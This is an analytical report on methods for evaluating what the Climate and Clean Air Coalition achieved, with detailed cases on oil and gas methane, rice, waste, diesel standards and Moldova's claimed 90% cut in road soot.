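In process tracing, a researcher lists the possible reasons for a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. The best evidence is dated documents, such as successive drafts of a law, minutes, budget papers and letters. Interviews also help, especially with people who have no reason to exaggerate the coalition's role.

Dates can show that the coalition didn't start a law, as when a ministry had nearly finished a soot law before its first contact with the coalition. The same reasoning applies to the Gothenburg Protocol's black carbon amendment. But a law's coming after a coalition project is only weak evidence that the project led to it, since many other things also happened before the law.

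Authorship is often better evidence. If a law copies an unusual emission limit from a report that the coalition paid for, coincidence becomes unlikely. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the coalition had mattered than if it hadn't:

*New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the coalition mattered ÷ chance of it if the coalition didn't)*

In another invented case, a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 2 (about 33%) that the coalition mattered. She puts the chance of finding copied wording at 60% if it mattered and 5% if it didn't, so finding it multiplies the odds by 12, to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Ministers thank most of their partners, so she puts the chance of a speech in which the minister thanks the coalition at 90% if it mattered and 80% if it didn't. On its own, the speech would raise the probability only from 33% to about 36%.

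The Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to limit HFCs, is a good case for this method. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition says that its partners "worked together to get an agreement". They did discuss it beforehand. At the coalition's September 2015 meeting, Canada said it supported a contact group to open negotiations under the Montreal Protocol. But Canada could have taken the same position without the coalition. Stronger evidence would be a government that opposed or doubted the amendment and changed its position after coalition work, with no better explanation for the change.

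Negotiations are also hard to trace because governments keep their instructions secret. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Evaluation of the Clean Air Agenda's International Actions Theme* (2016) was an internal government evaluation, but confidentiality still kept it from comparing what Canada had intended to achieve in UN climate talks with what it got. It relied on interviews with outsiders instead. Researchers studying the coalition from outside can expect even less access.

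Process tracing can show that the coalition contributed to a result, but seldom what share of the result is attributable to it. It is most useful alongside the calculation of years gained, because the documents that show who drafted a law may also show when the ministry had planned to pass it.

### Comparing members with non-members

A statistical approach called difference in differences uses countries outside the coalition to estimate what members would have done anyway:

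*Effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that average soot emissions start at 100 in both groups, then fall to 88 among members and 95 among non-members. The members' change is −12 and the non-members' change is −5, so the formula gives an effect of −7. Subtracting the non-members' change removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a worldwide fall in the price of cleaner engines.

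The calculation assumes that, without the coalition, both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount. This is unlikely because countries choose whether to join. Ireland joined in 2013 to show its commitment on climate and air pollution and to make its policies on the two more consistent, according to *Assessment of Actions to Support the Work* (Shine, 2018). A government with those aims might well have cut pollution faster than others even without the coalition.

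In the invented example, suppose members' pollution would have fallen to 90 without the coalition because they were already planning stricter rules. The coalition's true effect is then a drop of 2, from 90 to 88. The formula still gives 7 because it includes the extra reduction from those planned rules. The formula could also understate the effect. If countries join because their pollution is rising and they want help, the coalition may look useless or even harmful when it has in fact slowed the rise.

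The coalition's growth makes the comparison even harder. It had 46 state partners in February 2015 and 102 by the end of 2025, a little over half of the UN's 193 members. There are still countries to compare, but they are an increasingly unusual group. States that have stayed out for 14 years are a poor guide to what Ghana or Mexico would have done had they not joined.

Non-members may also benefit from the coalition's guidance and projects, and a treaty it helped to win would bind them too. Any of these could lower non-members' emissions, so comparing members with non-members could understate the coalition's effect.

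Coalition membership can also change a country's reported emissions without changing its actual emissions. When the coalition helps a country adopt a better way of estimating livestock emissions, as it did in the Central African Republic, the official figure may rise or fall even though the animals haven't changed. No statistical formula can correct for this unless researchers recalculate the earlier years by the new method.

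A researcher could reduce some of these problems by comparing countries that joined early with those that joined later, using only the years before the later group joined. Both groups eventually chose to join, so they should resemble each other more closely than members and non-members do. Their trends should also match before the early group joined, and if they don't, the comparison is suspect. But a government may join just as a new minister takes an interest in clean air, and the comparison then can't separate the minister's effect from the coalition's.

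Comparing countries by project funding would be a better test than comparing them by membership, because membership requires so little. The coalition could compare countries that received a grant with similar ones whose proposals were narrowly rejected. It could also choose at random which eligible countries enter the Accelerator first and compare them with those still waiting. The first seven countries have already started, and they include Brazil and Indonesia, which have few close equivalents. Randomizing the order of later groups would still help, but with so few countries, only a large effect would be detectable.

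### What evaluations have been published?

Few formal evaluations of the coalition are public. The closest to a full one is a 2015 mid-term review, which the coalition commissioned from an independent consultant. While the review was under way, IISD reported that the consultant was using a survey, interviews and existing documents, and that the recommendations were to feed into the coalition's five-year strategy. IISD's account includes no findings. Such a review can show whether partners found the coalition useful and whether projects produced what they had promised. Without a comparison group or new measurements, it could not easily show how much emissions fell because of the coalition.

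The coalition formally responded by asking the strategy's drafters to use the review and the work on indicators. In the debate that followed, according to IISD, the strategy consultant Richard Mills reported in September 2015 on talks with 30 state and non-state partners. He said the plan should build on the coalition's strengths, keep its voluntary approach and not require commitments. The ClimateWorks Foundation, a charitable funder, asked for numerical targets with deadlines, such as a 25% cut in these pollutants, but the Philippines was reluctant to discuss such targets.

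A target would have let outsiders check whether emissions fell as planned, though not why they fell. The coalition kept working on measurement. In March 2017, five years after it began, its scientists met experts in Ottawa to recommend ways to assess methane and black carbon projects, according to the coalition's *Our history* page.

Canada has published two reviews that mention the coalition, though both assess Canada's own international climate work. The 2016 evaluation covered April 2011 to June 2014 and a programme with a five-year budget of C$52.8 million. The coalition was one of several forums in that programme. The evaluators read documents, checked performance and financial data, and held 47 interviews, 25 of them with people in the two responsible departments. They listed the coalition among Canada's successes in influencing international climate initiatives, but wrote that it was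 "difficult to ascertain" how far any country's interventions had secured the results it wanted in the wider climate talks.

Some of the evidence for success was weak. One measure was the share of Canada's negotiating objectives that the talks met, which was 81% in 2012–13 and 71% in 2013–14. A country can score highly on that measure if other countries already share its objectives. Another was the number of meetings and calls, which rose from 19 to 21 over two years. The evaluators criticised this count as a measure of output and asked for better evidence of influence. Environment and Climate Change Canada and its partner department accepted all three formal recommendations, which covered relations with the provinces, communication of the programme's strategy and publicity for Canadian achievements, but not measurement of what the coalition had achieved.

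Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Report on the Horizontal evaluation of the International Climate Change Cooperation* (2021) covered April 2016 to December 2019 and drew on 58 interviews and three case studies. It noted that Canada had served on the coalition's steering committee and provided scientific advice and data. Some interviewees named the Kigali Amendment among the achievements of Canada's climate diplomacy, and the coalition also claims the amendment as a success of its partners. Both may have helped, but adding up the emissions each associates with the amendment would count them twice. The evaluators said they lacked the data to estimate the direct effect of Canada's international engagement on global emissions.

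Shine's Irish study examined what Ireland could contribute to the coalition and gain from it, so it serves as a guide to using membership. Neither that study nor the 2018 interviews by Unger and her colleagues tested the coalition's results.

UNEP (2024) assessed its wider climate action subprogramme from 2014 to mid-2023, using the performance of projects that had been evaluated. The assessment was meant to improve the subprogramme's design, coordination and delivery, not to estimate what one partnership changed in national policy. The UN's internal auditors, OIOS, then made five important recommendations in their *Audit of the climate action sub-programme at the United Nations Environment Programme* (2025).

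Comparable bodies have published more direct reviews. The NDC Partnership, which helps countries carry out their national climate pledges, commissioned the consultancy IPE Global to review its work programme in 2023. The NDC Partnership (2024) published its response to the recommendations. UNEP (2024) published a final evaluation of its projects for the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps developing countries obtain climate technology. These reviews don't by themselves establish what would have happened without these bodies, but they give outsiders findings to dispute.

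The shortage of public evaluations doesn't show that the coalition failed. Good measurement is expensive. Testing enough trucks to detect a change in soot, for example, could use up much of an average project grant of about $260,000. It is reasonable, then, not to run a full study of every project. But expense is a much weaker reason for not publishing a few detailed studies, particularly now that the annual budget has reached $43 million.

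### What to ask of each claimed result

The right method depends on the pollutant. Measurements suit methane from a particular landfill or gas plant, while a diesel rule calls for an estimate of the years gained. For HFCs, where governments acted largely through a treaty that covers members and non-members alike, process tracing is more promising than a comparison between the two groups. These questions apply to all of them:

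- **How far does the evidence go?** A plan, an enforced law and a measured fall in emissions are different achievements.
- **Who did the work?** The coalition may have paid for it, advised on it, or only reported what a partner did alone.
- **What was the starting point?** A claimed cut needs a baseline and the same method of measurement before and after.
- **What was already happening?** Earlier drafts, treaty deadlines and falling prices may explain the result.
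- **How long would the change have taken without the coalition?** The answer limits the number of years it can claim.
- **Who else claims the result?** Other donors, partnerships and the government itself may be counting the same tonnes.
- **Who checked?** A figure from the project's own staff needs more support than one from an independent team that published its data.

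## What did the coalition deliver on methane?

The coalition's record is easiest to test on methane, because the coalition has published figures for the tonnes of emissions avoided. Those figures come from a single programme for oil and gas companies. The coalition's other methane work includes scientific assessments, support for an international pledge, and advice to governments, cities and farmers. The evidence for what that work achieved consists mostly of documents and dates.

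### The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership

The coalition launched the partnership at a UN climate summit in New York in September 2014. Six companies joined at the start: Eni, Pemex, PTT, Southwestern Energy, Statoil and Total. By 2017 the partnership had ten members, which produced about 12.5% of the world's oil and gas. UNEP ran the secretariat and sat on the steering group with the American, British, Dutch and Norwegian governments and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American NGO.

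Each company agreed to look for methane from nine kinds of equipment and operation. *CCAC Oil & Gas Methane Partnership* (Swanson 2017), written by the partnership's administrator at the time, sets out the list and the terms of membership. Some sources, such as worn pipe fittings, release gas by accident, while others release it by design. Many valves at gas wells, for example, run on the pressure of the gas and vent a little each time they move. In compressors with oil-filled seals, the oil picks up gas that later escapes. The remaining sources are the packing around compressor rods, the units that dry the gas, storage tanks, and three kinds of venting at wells.

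At each site it enrolled, a company counted these sources and checked whether each already had a recommended control. If a source didn't, the company estimated its emissions, looked for a cost-effective fix and carried it out if feasible. The company then sent the coalition a confidential annual report and published a summary.

Each company chose which sites to enrol, with no minimum, and how quickly to add more. Statoil and Southwestern enrolled over 80% of the production sites they operated. The freedom to choose probably helped recruit companies, but it weakens the evidence, since a company could enrol the sites it already planned to repair. According to the Global Methane Initiative's *Oil and Gas Methane Partnership Initiative to Manage Methane Emissions*, companies also calculated their own reductions.

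The coalition has published several totals for the cuts that companies reported:

| Period | Methane avoided (tonnes) | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14,103 | November 2017 |
| 2016 | 8,689 | October 2017 |
| 2016–2017 | 12,668 | November 2017 |
| Three years | About 25,000 | 2018 |

The first and third figures, from the coalition's *Annual Report 2016-2017* (2017), add up to 26,771 tonnes, more than the three-year total in its *Oil and Gas Methane Partnership (OGMP)* (2018). The periods may overlap, or companies may have revised their numbers. The coalition's *Oil and Gas Methane Partnership releases 2nd Annual Report* (2017) gives the 2016 figure as 8,689 *million* tonnes, about 25 times humanity's annual methane emissions. IISD repeated the misprint but gave the carbon dioxide equivalent as 240,000 tonnes, which only makes sense for 8,689 tonnes of methane.

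To see how large the 12,668 tonnes are, compare them with all human-caused methane. OGCI, the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, is a group of large oil companies. It cites an estimate of around 350 million tonnes a year from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. If the 12,668 tonnes are one year's cut, then:

*12,668 ÷ 350,000,000 = 0.000036, or 0.0036%*

The world emits that much methane in about 19 minutes. The companies' own emissions are a fairer comparison. The IEA estimated methane emissions from all oil and gas at 76 million tonnes in 2015. If the ten companies emitted in proportion to their 12.5% share of production, they emitted about 9.5 million tonnes and cut that by 0.13%.

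Even a small cut in methane can be worth more than it costs. By 2017 the coalition had approved $4.1 million for all its oil and gas work. Its annual report for that year cites an estimate that a tonne of methane could do $3,600 of damage. At that rate, preventing about 1,140 tonnes, less than 5% of the 25,000 tonnes reported, would avoid enough damage to cover the $4.1 million. This calculation leaves out what the companies spent on repairs, though they could recover some of that by selling the gas they saved.

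So the partnership was a bargain if it caused at least a twentieth of the reported cuts, but it is harder to tell whether it did. Its list of nine emission sources came partly from Natural Gas STAR, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency whose members had been reporting cuts since 1993. In 2017 the programme's pipeline companies alone reported cuts of 9.1 billion cubic feet, or roughly 175,000 tonnes, about 14 times the coalition's figure. The coalition added to this by taking a similar method abroad. By 2018 companies had surveyed sites in 15 countries, including Angola, Kazakhstan and Tunisia.

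The reported cuts also leave out increases elsewhere in the same companies. In 2016 the methane emissions of seven OGCI members rose by 24%, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGCI annual report affirms gas’s role in reaching lower carbon future*. One company had absorbed a large acquisition and another had maintenance problems with its compressors. Some companies belonged to both OGCI and the partnership, so they may have been fixing valves at one site while emitting more overall.

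The 12,668 tonnes are reasonable evidence that companies made repairs, but not that the coalition caused those repairs. To show that, an evaluator would need a list of the repairs companies had planned before they joined, and a check of the totals by someone other than the companies.

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *A Decade of Success Paves the Way for SLCP Reductions* (2022) traces a series of scientific studies to meetings at which the partnership's members recognised that they lacked data. The Environmental Defense Fund and ten OGCI companies committed over $6 million to the studies. Researchers used planes, boats and satellites to measure methane, and one team found that the worst 2% of sites produced 20% of emissions. A regulator who can find those few sites can achieve a lot with a small staff. However, the Environmental Defense Fund had already led similar studies in the United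 States and might have taken them abroad without the coalition.

### A stricter successor

In November 2020 UNEP, the coalition, the European Commission, the Environmental Defense Fund and 62 companies launched OGMP 2.0, a new version of the Oil & Gas Methane Partnership. The coalition's page *The CCAC Oil & Gas Methane Partnership* describes the changes, most of which closed gaps in the old terms.

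| | First partnership, 2014 | OGMP 2.0, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Nine | Every source of a significant size |
| Sites | Those the company chose | All sites, including those it part-owns but doesn't run |
| Parts of the industry | Mainly production | Production, transport and distribution |
| Deadline | None | Three years for sites it runs, five for the others |
| Target | None | Each company announces its own |

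Companies now report at one of five levels. At the first, a company gives a single figure for a site or a whole country. At the second, it divides the figure into broad categories. At the third, it breaks emissions down by type of equipment, using standard emission rates, and at the fourth it uses rates specific to its own equipment instead. At the fifth, it also measures the whole site, for example with a drone or a plane, and compares the result with its list of sources, a comparison the old scheme did not require. If the list adds up to 80 kilograms an hour and the drone measures 120, the company has missed a leak or one of the measurements is wrong.

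By October 2026 the new partnership had 163 companies in 90 countries, according to UNEP's *The Oil & Gas Methane Partnership 2.0* page. They produced 43% of the world's oil and gas, and 69% of their reported emissions were based on measurements. UNEP put the number of companies at 164 in a statement of 12 November, carried by Business News This Week (2026). Earlier in the year, UNEP (2026) had put the share of production at around 45%, so the partnership has gained members while its share has fallen slightly.

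The 43% is the share of production whose owners have agreed to report, and doesn't measure how much methane they have cut. Reported emissions totals are also a poor measure of cuts, since they can jump when a company starts measuring properly and fall when it sells a leaky site. UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory, or IMEO (2022), found that members had sold 2.8% of the assets in their reports, nearly all of them to companies outside the partnership. The buyers could run those sites as before, and the methane would no longer appear in the partnership's totals.

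The coalition deserves some credit for OGMP 2.0 because it created the original partnership and helped launch this one. UNEP and the Environmental Defense Fund worked on both. But UNEP now runs OGMP 2.0 as part of its observatory, and no one can tell how much later the same organisations would have built such a scheme without the coalition.

### UNEP's satellite alerts

The observatory also runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which has notified governments and operators of large methane plumes since 2022. This programme is separate from the coalition, although UNEP hosts both. The coalition says its oil and gas partnership spurred the observatory's creation, which would make the alerts at most a distant result of the coalition's work.

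By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 large sources in 13 countries. The five most recent, in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico, accounted for 125,000 tonnes of methane, about ten times the 12,668 tonnes from the coalition's partnership.

UNEP equated those 125,000 tonnes with nearly 2.5 million cars driven for a year, or about 0.05 tonnes of methane per car. The coalition had equated its 25,000 tonnes with 134,000 cars, or about 0.19 tonnes per car. UNEP probably measured methane's warming over 20 years and the coalition over 100. Comparing the two programmes in cars would therefore overstate the difference almost fourfold.

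The effect of an alert is easier to trace than that of a policy workshop. A satellite detects a plume, an official receives a message, and a later pass shows whether the plume has gone. Without the alert, the operator might still have fixed the leak, probably weeks or months later, but an evaluator could estimate that delay from how long similar leaks lasted before the alerts began.

### The Global Methane Assessment and the pledge

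In 2021 the coalition and UNEP published the Global Methane Assessment, a counterpart to UNEP's 2011 assessment of soot and ozone. The researchers used five computer models of the atmosphere and climate to calculate how methane cuts would change temperature and ground-level ozone, then used those changes to work out the effects on health and crops.

According to UNEP's *Climate and Clean Air Coalition (CCAC)* page, researchers concluded that by 2030 the world could be emitting up to 45% less human-caused methane, a cut of 180 million tonnes a year. Temperatures in the 2040s would then be almost 0.3°C lower than otherwise. Each year, 255,000 fewer people would die early and farmers would lose 26 million tonnes less of their crops.

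Dividing the deaths by the tonnes gives about 1,400 deaths per million tonnes of methane. At that rate, a cut of 12,668 tonnes would prevent about 18 deaths. Such figures give health ministries a reason to care about rural gas leaks. The coalition also turned the results into an online tool where governments can enter a methane target and see the estimated benefits for their country.

Later in 2021, the United States, the European Union and more than 100 countries launched the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary promise to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. It now includes 159 countries and the EU.

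The assessment gave the pledge's sponsors fresh evidence that a large cut was feasible, so it may well have helped them recruit. The United States may also have influenced the coalition, because it began co-chairing it that same year and could use it to support a policy it already wanted. An early American or European draft of the pledge that took its target or wording from the assessment would be stronger evidence of the assessment's influence than the timing is.

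The coalition's second role, providing secretariat functions for the pledge, is easier to verify. It is the first point of contact for countries that sign, and signatories eligible for foreign aid can get money from it to write a national methane plan. By the end of 2025, 23 of these plans were complete. The pledge would probably have faded faster without an office, but UNEP or the IEA could have provided one. The coalition can therefore claim credit for the pledge's working office, but not for the pledge itself or the cuts that countries make under it.

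### Help for regulators

The coalition's own partners never expected voluntary reporting to be enough. The Environmental Defense Fund wrote in *Oil and Gas Industry Leaders Begin Waking Up, Stepping Forward on Methane* (2016) that no single initiative of this kind was likely to suffice, and it called for performance standards for the whole industry. In November 2016, ministers from 21 coalition countries met in Marrakech, called oil and gas methane "the next big climate opportunity" and agreed to adopt policies to reduce it (Brownstein, *Global Climate Action Quickens*, 2016). The countries included Mexico, Colombia and Nigeria, which all later received help from the coalition.

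The coalition lists Mexico's 2018 rule on methane from oil and gas among its partners' major successes. But in June 2016, five months before the Marrakech statement, Mexico had promised jointly with Canada and the United States to cut the sector's methane by 40 to 45%. The coalition wrote in its 2016–2017 annual report that this promise led to the regulatory proceedings in Mexico and Canada. So the Mexican rule didn't begin with the Marrakech statement. The coalition's help with inspection, leak detection and data may have made the rule work better, and inspection records could show whether it did.

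Colombia became the first South American country to regulate methane from oil and gas. The coalition assessed the country's needs and held workshops there. A consultant at the mining and energy ministry said the Marrakech statement and Colombia's other climate commitments had helped strengthen the sector's own commitment. An acknowledgement like this is weak evidence of the coalition's influence. Leak-detection clauses that closely followed the workshop materials would be much stronger evidence.

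**Nigeria** had draft regulations in early 2022, when an environment ministry official praised the coalition for putting her colleagues in touch with experts abroad. In 2026 the IEA named Nigeria, with Colombia and the EU, among those with comprehensive methane regulations. The drafts evidently became law, which makes them an outcome rather than just an output. Nigeria was also making progress on its own. It had cut gas flaring by 70% since 2000, and it set up a scheme to sell flared gas in October 2016, the month before the Marrakech meeting.

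The coalition plausibly contributed to the quality or enforcement of a rule in each of the three countries. The evidence doesn't show that any of them would have had no rule without the coalition.

Since 2024 the coalition has done this work more systematically through its Fossil Fuel Regulatory Programme, which it runs with the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental NGO. The programme offers to help up to 20 producing countries design and implement methane rules. In October 2025 it added a network in which regulators from different countries can share experience that is hard to learn from a manual, such as how companies tried to get around a ban on venting.

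At COP30 in November 2025, 11 countries signed a British-led statement promising to cut the fossil fuel industry's methane intensity, the amount of methane lost per unit of fuel produced, to near zero. About half as many countries signed as in Marrakech nine years earlier, but the goal is more specific. Other governments can still join by writing to the coalition's secretariat. The statement is a promise to regulate, so it will have little effect until the signatories pass and enforce rules.

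It is too early to look for lower emissions from the regulatory programme. By the end of 2025, the coalition's completed projects since 2022 had helped develop or strengthen four policies and regulations across all pollutants. The coalition expected its full portfolio to lead to 37 new or stronger laws and regulations by 2028. According to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, Brazil, Ghana and Kazakhstan are now introducing rules for oil and gas production. All three belong to the coalition, which could publish any advice it has given them alongside drafts of the rules from before and after that advice, so that outsiders could see what changed.

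### Rice and waste

Farming produces more methane than the oil and gas industry does, and growing rice is one of the easier parts of farming to change. In a flooded field, water keeps oxygen out of the soil, and microbes that live without oxygen turn dead plant matter into methane. If farmers let the field dry out between floodings, air reaches the soil and the microbes produce less. The coalition estimated in 2017 that full use of this technique could cut emissions from rice paddies by over 30%.

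The coalition has paid for a project on rice methane in the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, at those governments' request. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) carries out the project, which aims to make low-emission methods the most practical and profitable choice for farmers. The coalition describes the project in its 2025 annual report but does not give a measured cut in methane.

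An evaluator could measure such a cut. IRRI researchers already place a closed chamber over part of a rice field and track how fast methane builds up inside. If a chamber covering a quarter of a square metre gains 1 milligram in an hour, the field emits 4 milligrams per square metre an hour, or nearly 1 kilogram per hectare a day. Repeating the test through a season in drained and neighbouring flooded fields would give the saving per hectare. The evaluator would also need to know how many farmers kept draining their fields after the project ended, and how many would have done so anyway to save on pumping. Drying the soil can also release more nitrous oxide, a long-lived greenhouse gas, so a full test would measure both gases.

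The waste projects have the same gap. By 2017 the coalition had approved $6.3 million for them and completed 18 city work plans and baseline assessments of 35 cities. São Paulo had begun a programme to bring composting to all its municipal schools by 2020, and the coalition said that around 1,500 schools could deliver 4% of the state's emission target for that year. That figure was a projection that assumed the plan would succeed, not a measured reduction. At COP30, 25 cities joined a further initiative that aims to cut emissions from organic waste by 30% by 2030.

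The 35 baselines may turn out to be the most useful part of this work for judging results. They record how the cities handled their waste before most of the later work began, so a researcher could return to some of those cities and compare them with similar cities outside the network.

### What else was cutting methane?

Governments were already acting for their own reasons. Norway banned routine flaring in 1971, has taxed the flaring and venting of gas since 2015, and has the lowest methane intensity of any producer. Canada and the EU have recently adopted strong rules on production. From 2030 the EU will also require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a limit on methane intensity, which gives exporters a commercial reason to measure emissions and repair leaks even without the coalition's advice. California and Ohio announced rules while the first partnership was running. China, which hasn't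 joined the pledge, is the largest emitter of methane from fossil fuels. Tighter rules and changes in coal production there seem to have slowed the growth of emissions from mines.

Companies also had reasons to cut methane that were independent of the coalition. They can't sell gas that leaks, and the coalition itself reported that one Mexican facility had saved $53 million in 2015–2016. A gas company that fears losing its market also has good reason to fix leaks and publicise the repairs. When Statoil's chief executive presented the partnership's first results in 2016, he said that dealing with methane was key to making gas credible in a low-carbon future.

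Higher gas prices give companies more reason to capture methane. Conflict in the Middle East has disrupted about a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied gas and pushed up fuel prices in 2026. If companies capture more methane this year, higher prices will be an obvious explanation.

But companies have left cheap methane cuts undone for years. The IEA estimates that the fossil fuel industry could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of methane a year at no net cost, even at 2025 prices. In 2017 it said that companies could avoid 40 to 50% of methane from oil and gas at no net cost. Cost is therefore not the only obstacle, and giving companies information has not been enough. The IEA finds that voluntary industry pledges alone cover less than 10% of world oil and gas production, and concludes that most of the industry is following governments. That makes the coalition's help to regulators a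 more promising route to large cuts than its reporting scheme.

Other funders claim some of the same results. EPA's *U.S. Government's International Methane Mitigation Activities* (2019) credits the Global Methane Initiative and the coalition together with more than 1,100 projects between 2005 and 2017, and with cuts equal to nearly 370 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The coalition did not exist for the first seven of those years. Its 12,668 tonnes of methane equal about 0.35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by the usual hundred-year conversion, under 1% of the 39.3 million that EPA reported for 2017 alone.

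### Are methane emissions falling?

Global methane emissions have not fallen. In 2026 the IEA estimated methane emissions from fossil fuels at 124 million tonnes a year, with 45 million from oil, 43 million from coal and 36 million from gas. It found no sign of a decline in 2025, when production of all three fuels reached record highs.

These figures are uncertain. The IEA's *Energy-related methane emissions have still not reached a definitive peak* estimated that energy-related methane emissions were about 80% higher than countries report to the UN. That gap is a reason to trust satellite and site measurements over national totals, and it makes the coalition's work on better data worthwhile even when it doesn't immediately lead to cuts.

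One encouraging trend is that oil and gas producers now lose about 10% less methane per unit of output than in 2019, the IEA estimates. Oil and gas together emit 81 million tonnes of methane, and about 80% of that, or 65 million tonnes, comes from production. At the 2019 loss rate, production would emit about 72 million tonnes (65 ÷ 0.9). The difference, about 7 million tonnes, is a rough upper limit on what anyone could have achieved since 2019.

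The improvement therefore amounts to around 7 million tonnes a year, or 2% of human-caused methane. This is the combined effect of every rule, repair, price rise and voluntary scheme since 2019. The coalition's contribution is almost certainly far smaller, and could exceed 7 million tonnes only if methane losses would otherwise have got worse.

The coalition's latest assessment, the Global Methane Status Report 2025, projects that methane emissions in 2030 would be at most 8% below their 2020 level if every country fully carried out its existing national climate pledge and methane plan. This would still be the largest sustained fall since the Industrial Revolution. It would cut emissions by 28 million tonnes from a base of roughly 350 million, whereas the Global Methane Pledge requires a cut of about 105 million.

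That leaves nearly three-quarters of the promised cut without a plan, four years before the deadline. Forecasts for 2030 have improved, however. In its *Assessments*, the coalition attributes the improvement to national policies, industry-specific rules and market shifts. It may have helped with some of the policies and rules, but by its own account, most of the credit goes to governments and markets.

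## What did the coalition deliver on black carbon?

The coalition's most striking claims about black carbon are a 90% cut in soot from Moldova's roads, 360 cleaner brick kilns in Nepal and a 95% drop in field burning in some villages in Punjab. The Moldovan figure is a target. The evidence for the kilns is better, though some of the published numbers are inconsistent.

### Why soot is hard to count

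A gas company can put a meter on a pipe, but nobody can meter every stove, truck and rubbish fire in a country. Officials have to estimate the soot:

*Emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity*

The second number, called an emission factor, can be badly wrong. *A Comparative Study of Stack Emissions from Straight-Line and Zigzag Brick Kilns in Nepal* (Sangeet Nepal, Parth Sarathi Mahapatra and colleagues, 2019) reports smoke measurements from seven kilns. At one kiln, readings ranged from 0.0001 to 0.4 grams of black carbon per kilogram of brick. The paper also cites earlier estimates for the same type of kiln in Bangladesh, where one study gave an average of 0.03 grams and another gave 0.9. A district that fires a million tonnes of brick a year would emit 30 tonnes of black carbon by the first estimate and 900 by the second.

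Even countries with good statistics report black carbon incompletely. Redeyoff and Schindlbacher (2024), in *Reporting of Black Carbon emissions*, compared the figures that governments submit under the long-range air pollution convention. Reporting is voluntary, and 42 countries took part in 2024. Of these, 24 gave no estimate or no information on their method for black carbon from burning crop waste, and 18 gave none for gas flaring. If a country reports fine particles but not black carbon, the convention's data centre may estimate black carbon as a standard fraction of the particles.

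One of the coalition's more useful contributions is better measurement of black carbon emissions. In 2016 its ministers approved support for inventories in 22 countries, and eight had finished theirs by mid-2020, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Annual Report* for 2019–2020. The coalition also published a method for sampling kiln smoke and helped to measure emission factors for Colombian kilns. Outsiders can use this work to check claims, though it does not itself reduce soot. In Moldova, for example, officials whom the coalition had trained compiled the national figures that now cast doubt on its 90% claim.

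### Cleaner diesel

A filter in a truck's exhaust can trap nearly all the soot, but sulphur in the fuel damages the equipment. Governments therefore need to clean up fuel before strict exhaust limits can work. AQMx, an online guide to air quality management, recommends at most 10 parts per million of sulphur. With fuel that clean, a country can adopt Euro VI, the strict European truck standard, and cut particle emissions by up to 90% from pre-reform levels.

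In 2016 the coalition's ministers endorsed a global strategy that combined cleaner fuel with stricter vehicle standards. It aimed to cut soot and fine particles from the world's diesel road vehicles by more than 90%, according to F+L Magazine's *Global strategy to introduce low sulphur fuels and cleaner diesel vehicles*. The coalition reported that 38 member countries had promised to draw up national plans, and that 40 countries had ultra-low-sulphur diesel standards by 2020. It did not say how many of those 40 had adopted them since 2016, or how many would have done so without the strategy.

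The most promising diesel result is in West Africa. The coalition paid for technical workshops, after which ministers from all 15 countries of the regional bloc ECOWAS agreed on common rules:

- Imported petrol and diesel may contain at most 50 ppm of sulphur from January 2020, and fuel from the region's own refineries must meet the same limit from 2025.
- Vehicles must meet the Euro 4/IV exhaust standard, which is weaker than Euro VI.
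- Imported cars and vans may be at most 5 years old, and imported trucks and buses at most 10.

The region imports about 80% of its fuel, so a rule on imports can change most of what drivers buy without rebuilding refineries. But the sulphur limit is five times the level Euro VI requires, and countries have ten years to comply. Testing fuel from filling stations would show whether governments enforce the rules they adopted.

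The work on buses has produced mainly promises. In 2017 four of the world's largest bus and engine makers committed to offering soot-free engines in 20 megacities. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Annual report* for 2020–2021 credits the coalition's work with a goal of 10,000 electric buses by 2030 in Jakarta and a new committee on green buses in Johannesburg. Buses are far easier to count than stoves or rubbish fires. A city knows which buses it has scrapped and how far they ran, so the coalition could publish a reasonable estimate of the soot avoided for each fleet.

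### Did Moldova cut soot from its roads by 90%?

In its 2019–2020 report, the coalition wrote that Moldova had upgraded its fuels and vehicles "to achieve 90% reductions" in fine particles and black carbon from road transport. *Moldova on clear path to eliminating air pollution from road transport* (2019), which the coalition published a few months after the country's new fuel law, gives 90% as the global strategy's goal for roads worldwide, not as a measurement from Moldova.

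Moldova had no rules on fuel quality before February 2019, and fuel from outside the EU could contain up to 350 ppm of sulphur. The law lowered the limit to 10 ppm in one step. However, according to the same article, Moldova had yet to adopt EU vehicle standards, and an official complained that poor-quality cars still polluted whatever fuel they burned. To cut road soot by 90% within about a year of the law, Moldovans would have had to replace or refit most of their diesel vehicles.

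National figures don't show such a fall. *Informative Inventory Report of the Republic of Moldova 1990-2022* (Drucioc, Bogdevich and colleagues, 2024), the country's official inventory, estimates black carbon from all sources at 700 tonnes in 2010, 1,360 in 2015 and 2,090 in 2022. These totals include homes, industry and waste, so road emissions could have fallen between 2015 and 2022 if emissions from other sources rose by more than 730 tonnes. Some of the increase may come from changes in data or methods. The inventory doesn't disprove a cut in road emissions, but it makes a large one harder to believe without separate evidence.

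The coalition claims, more modestly, that it sped up the fuel law. It helped Moldova survey its fuel and build a database of imported vehicles, and Stela Drucioc of the environment ministry called the coalition and UNEP a "catalyst". She was also the coalition's contact in the Moldovan government and later the lead compiler of the inventory, so she knew the work well but wasn't neutral.

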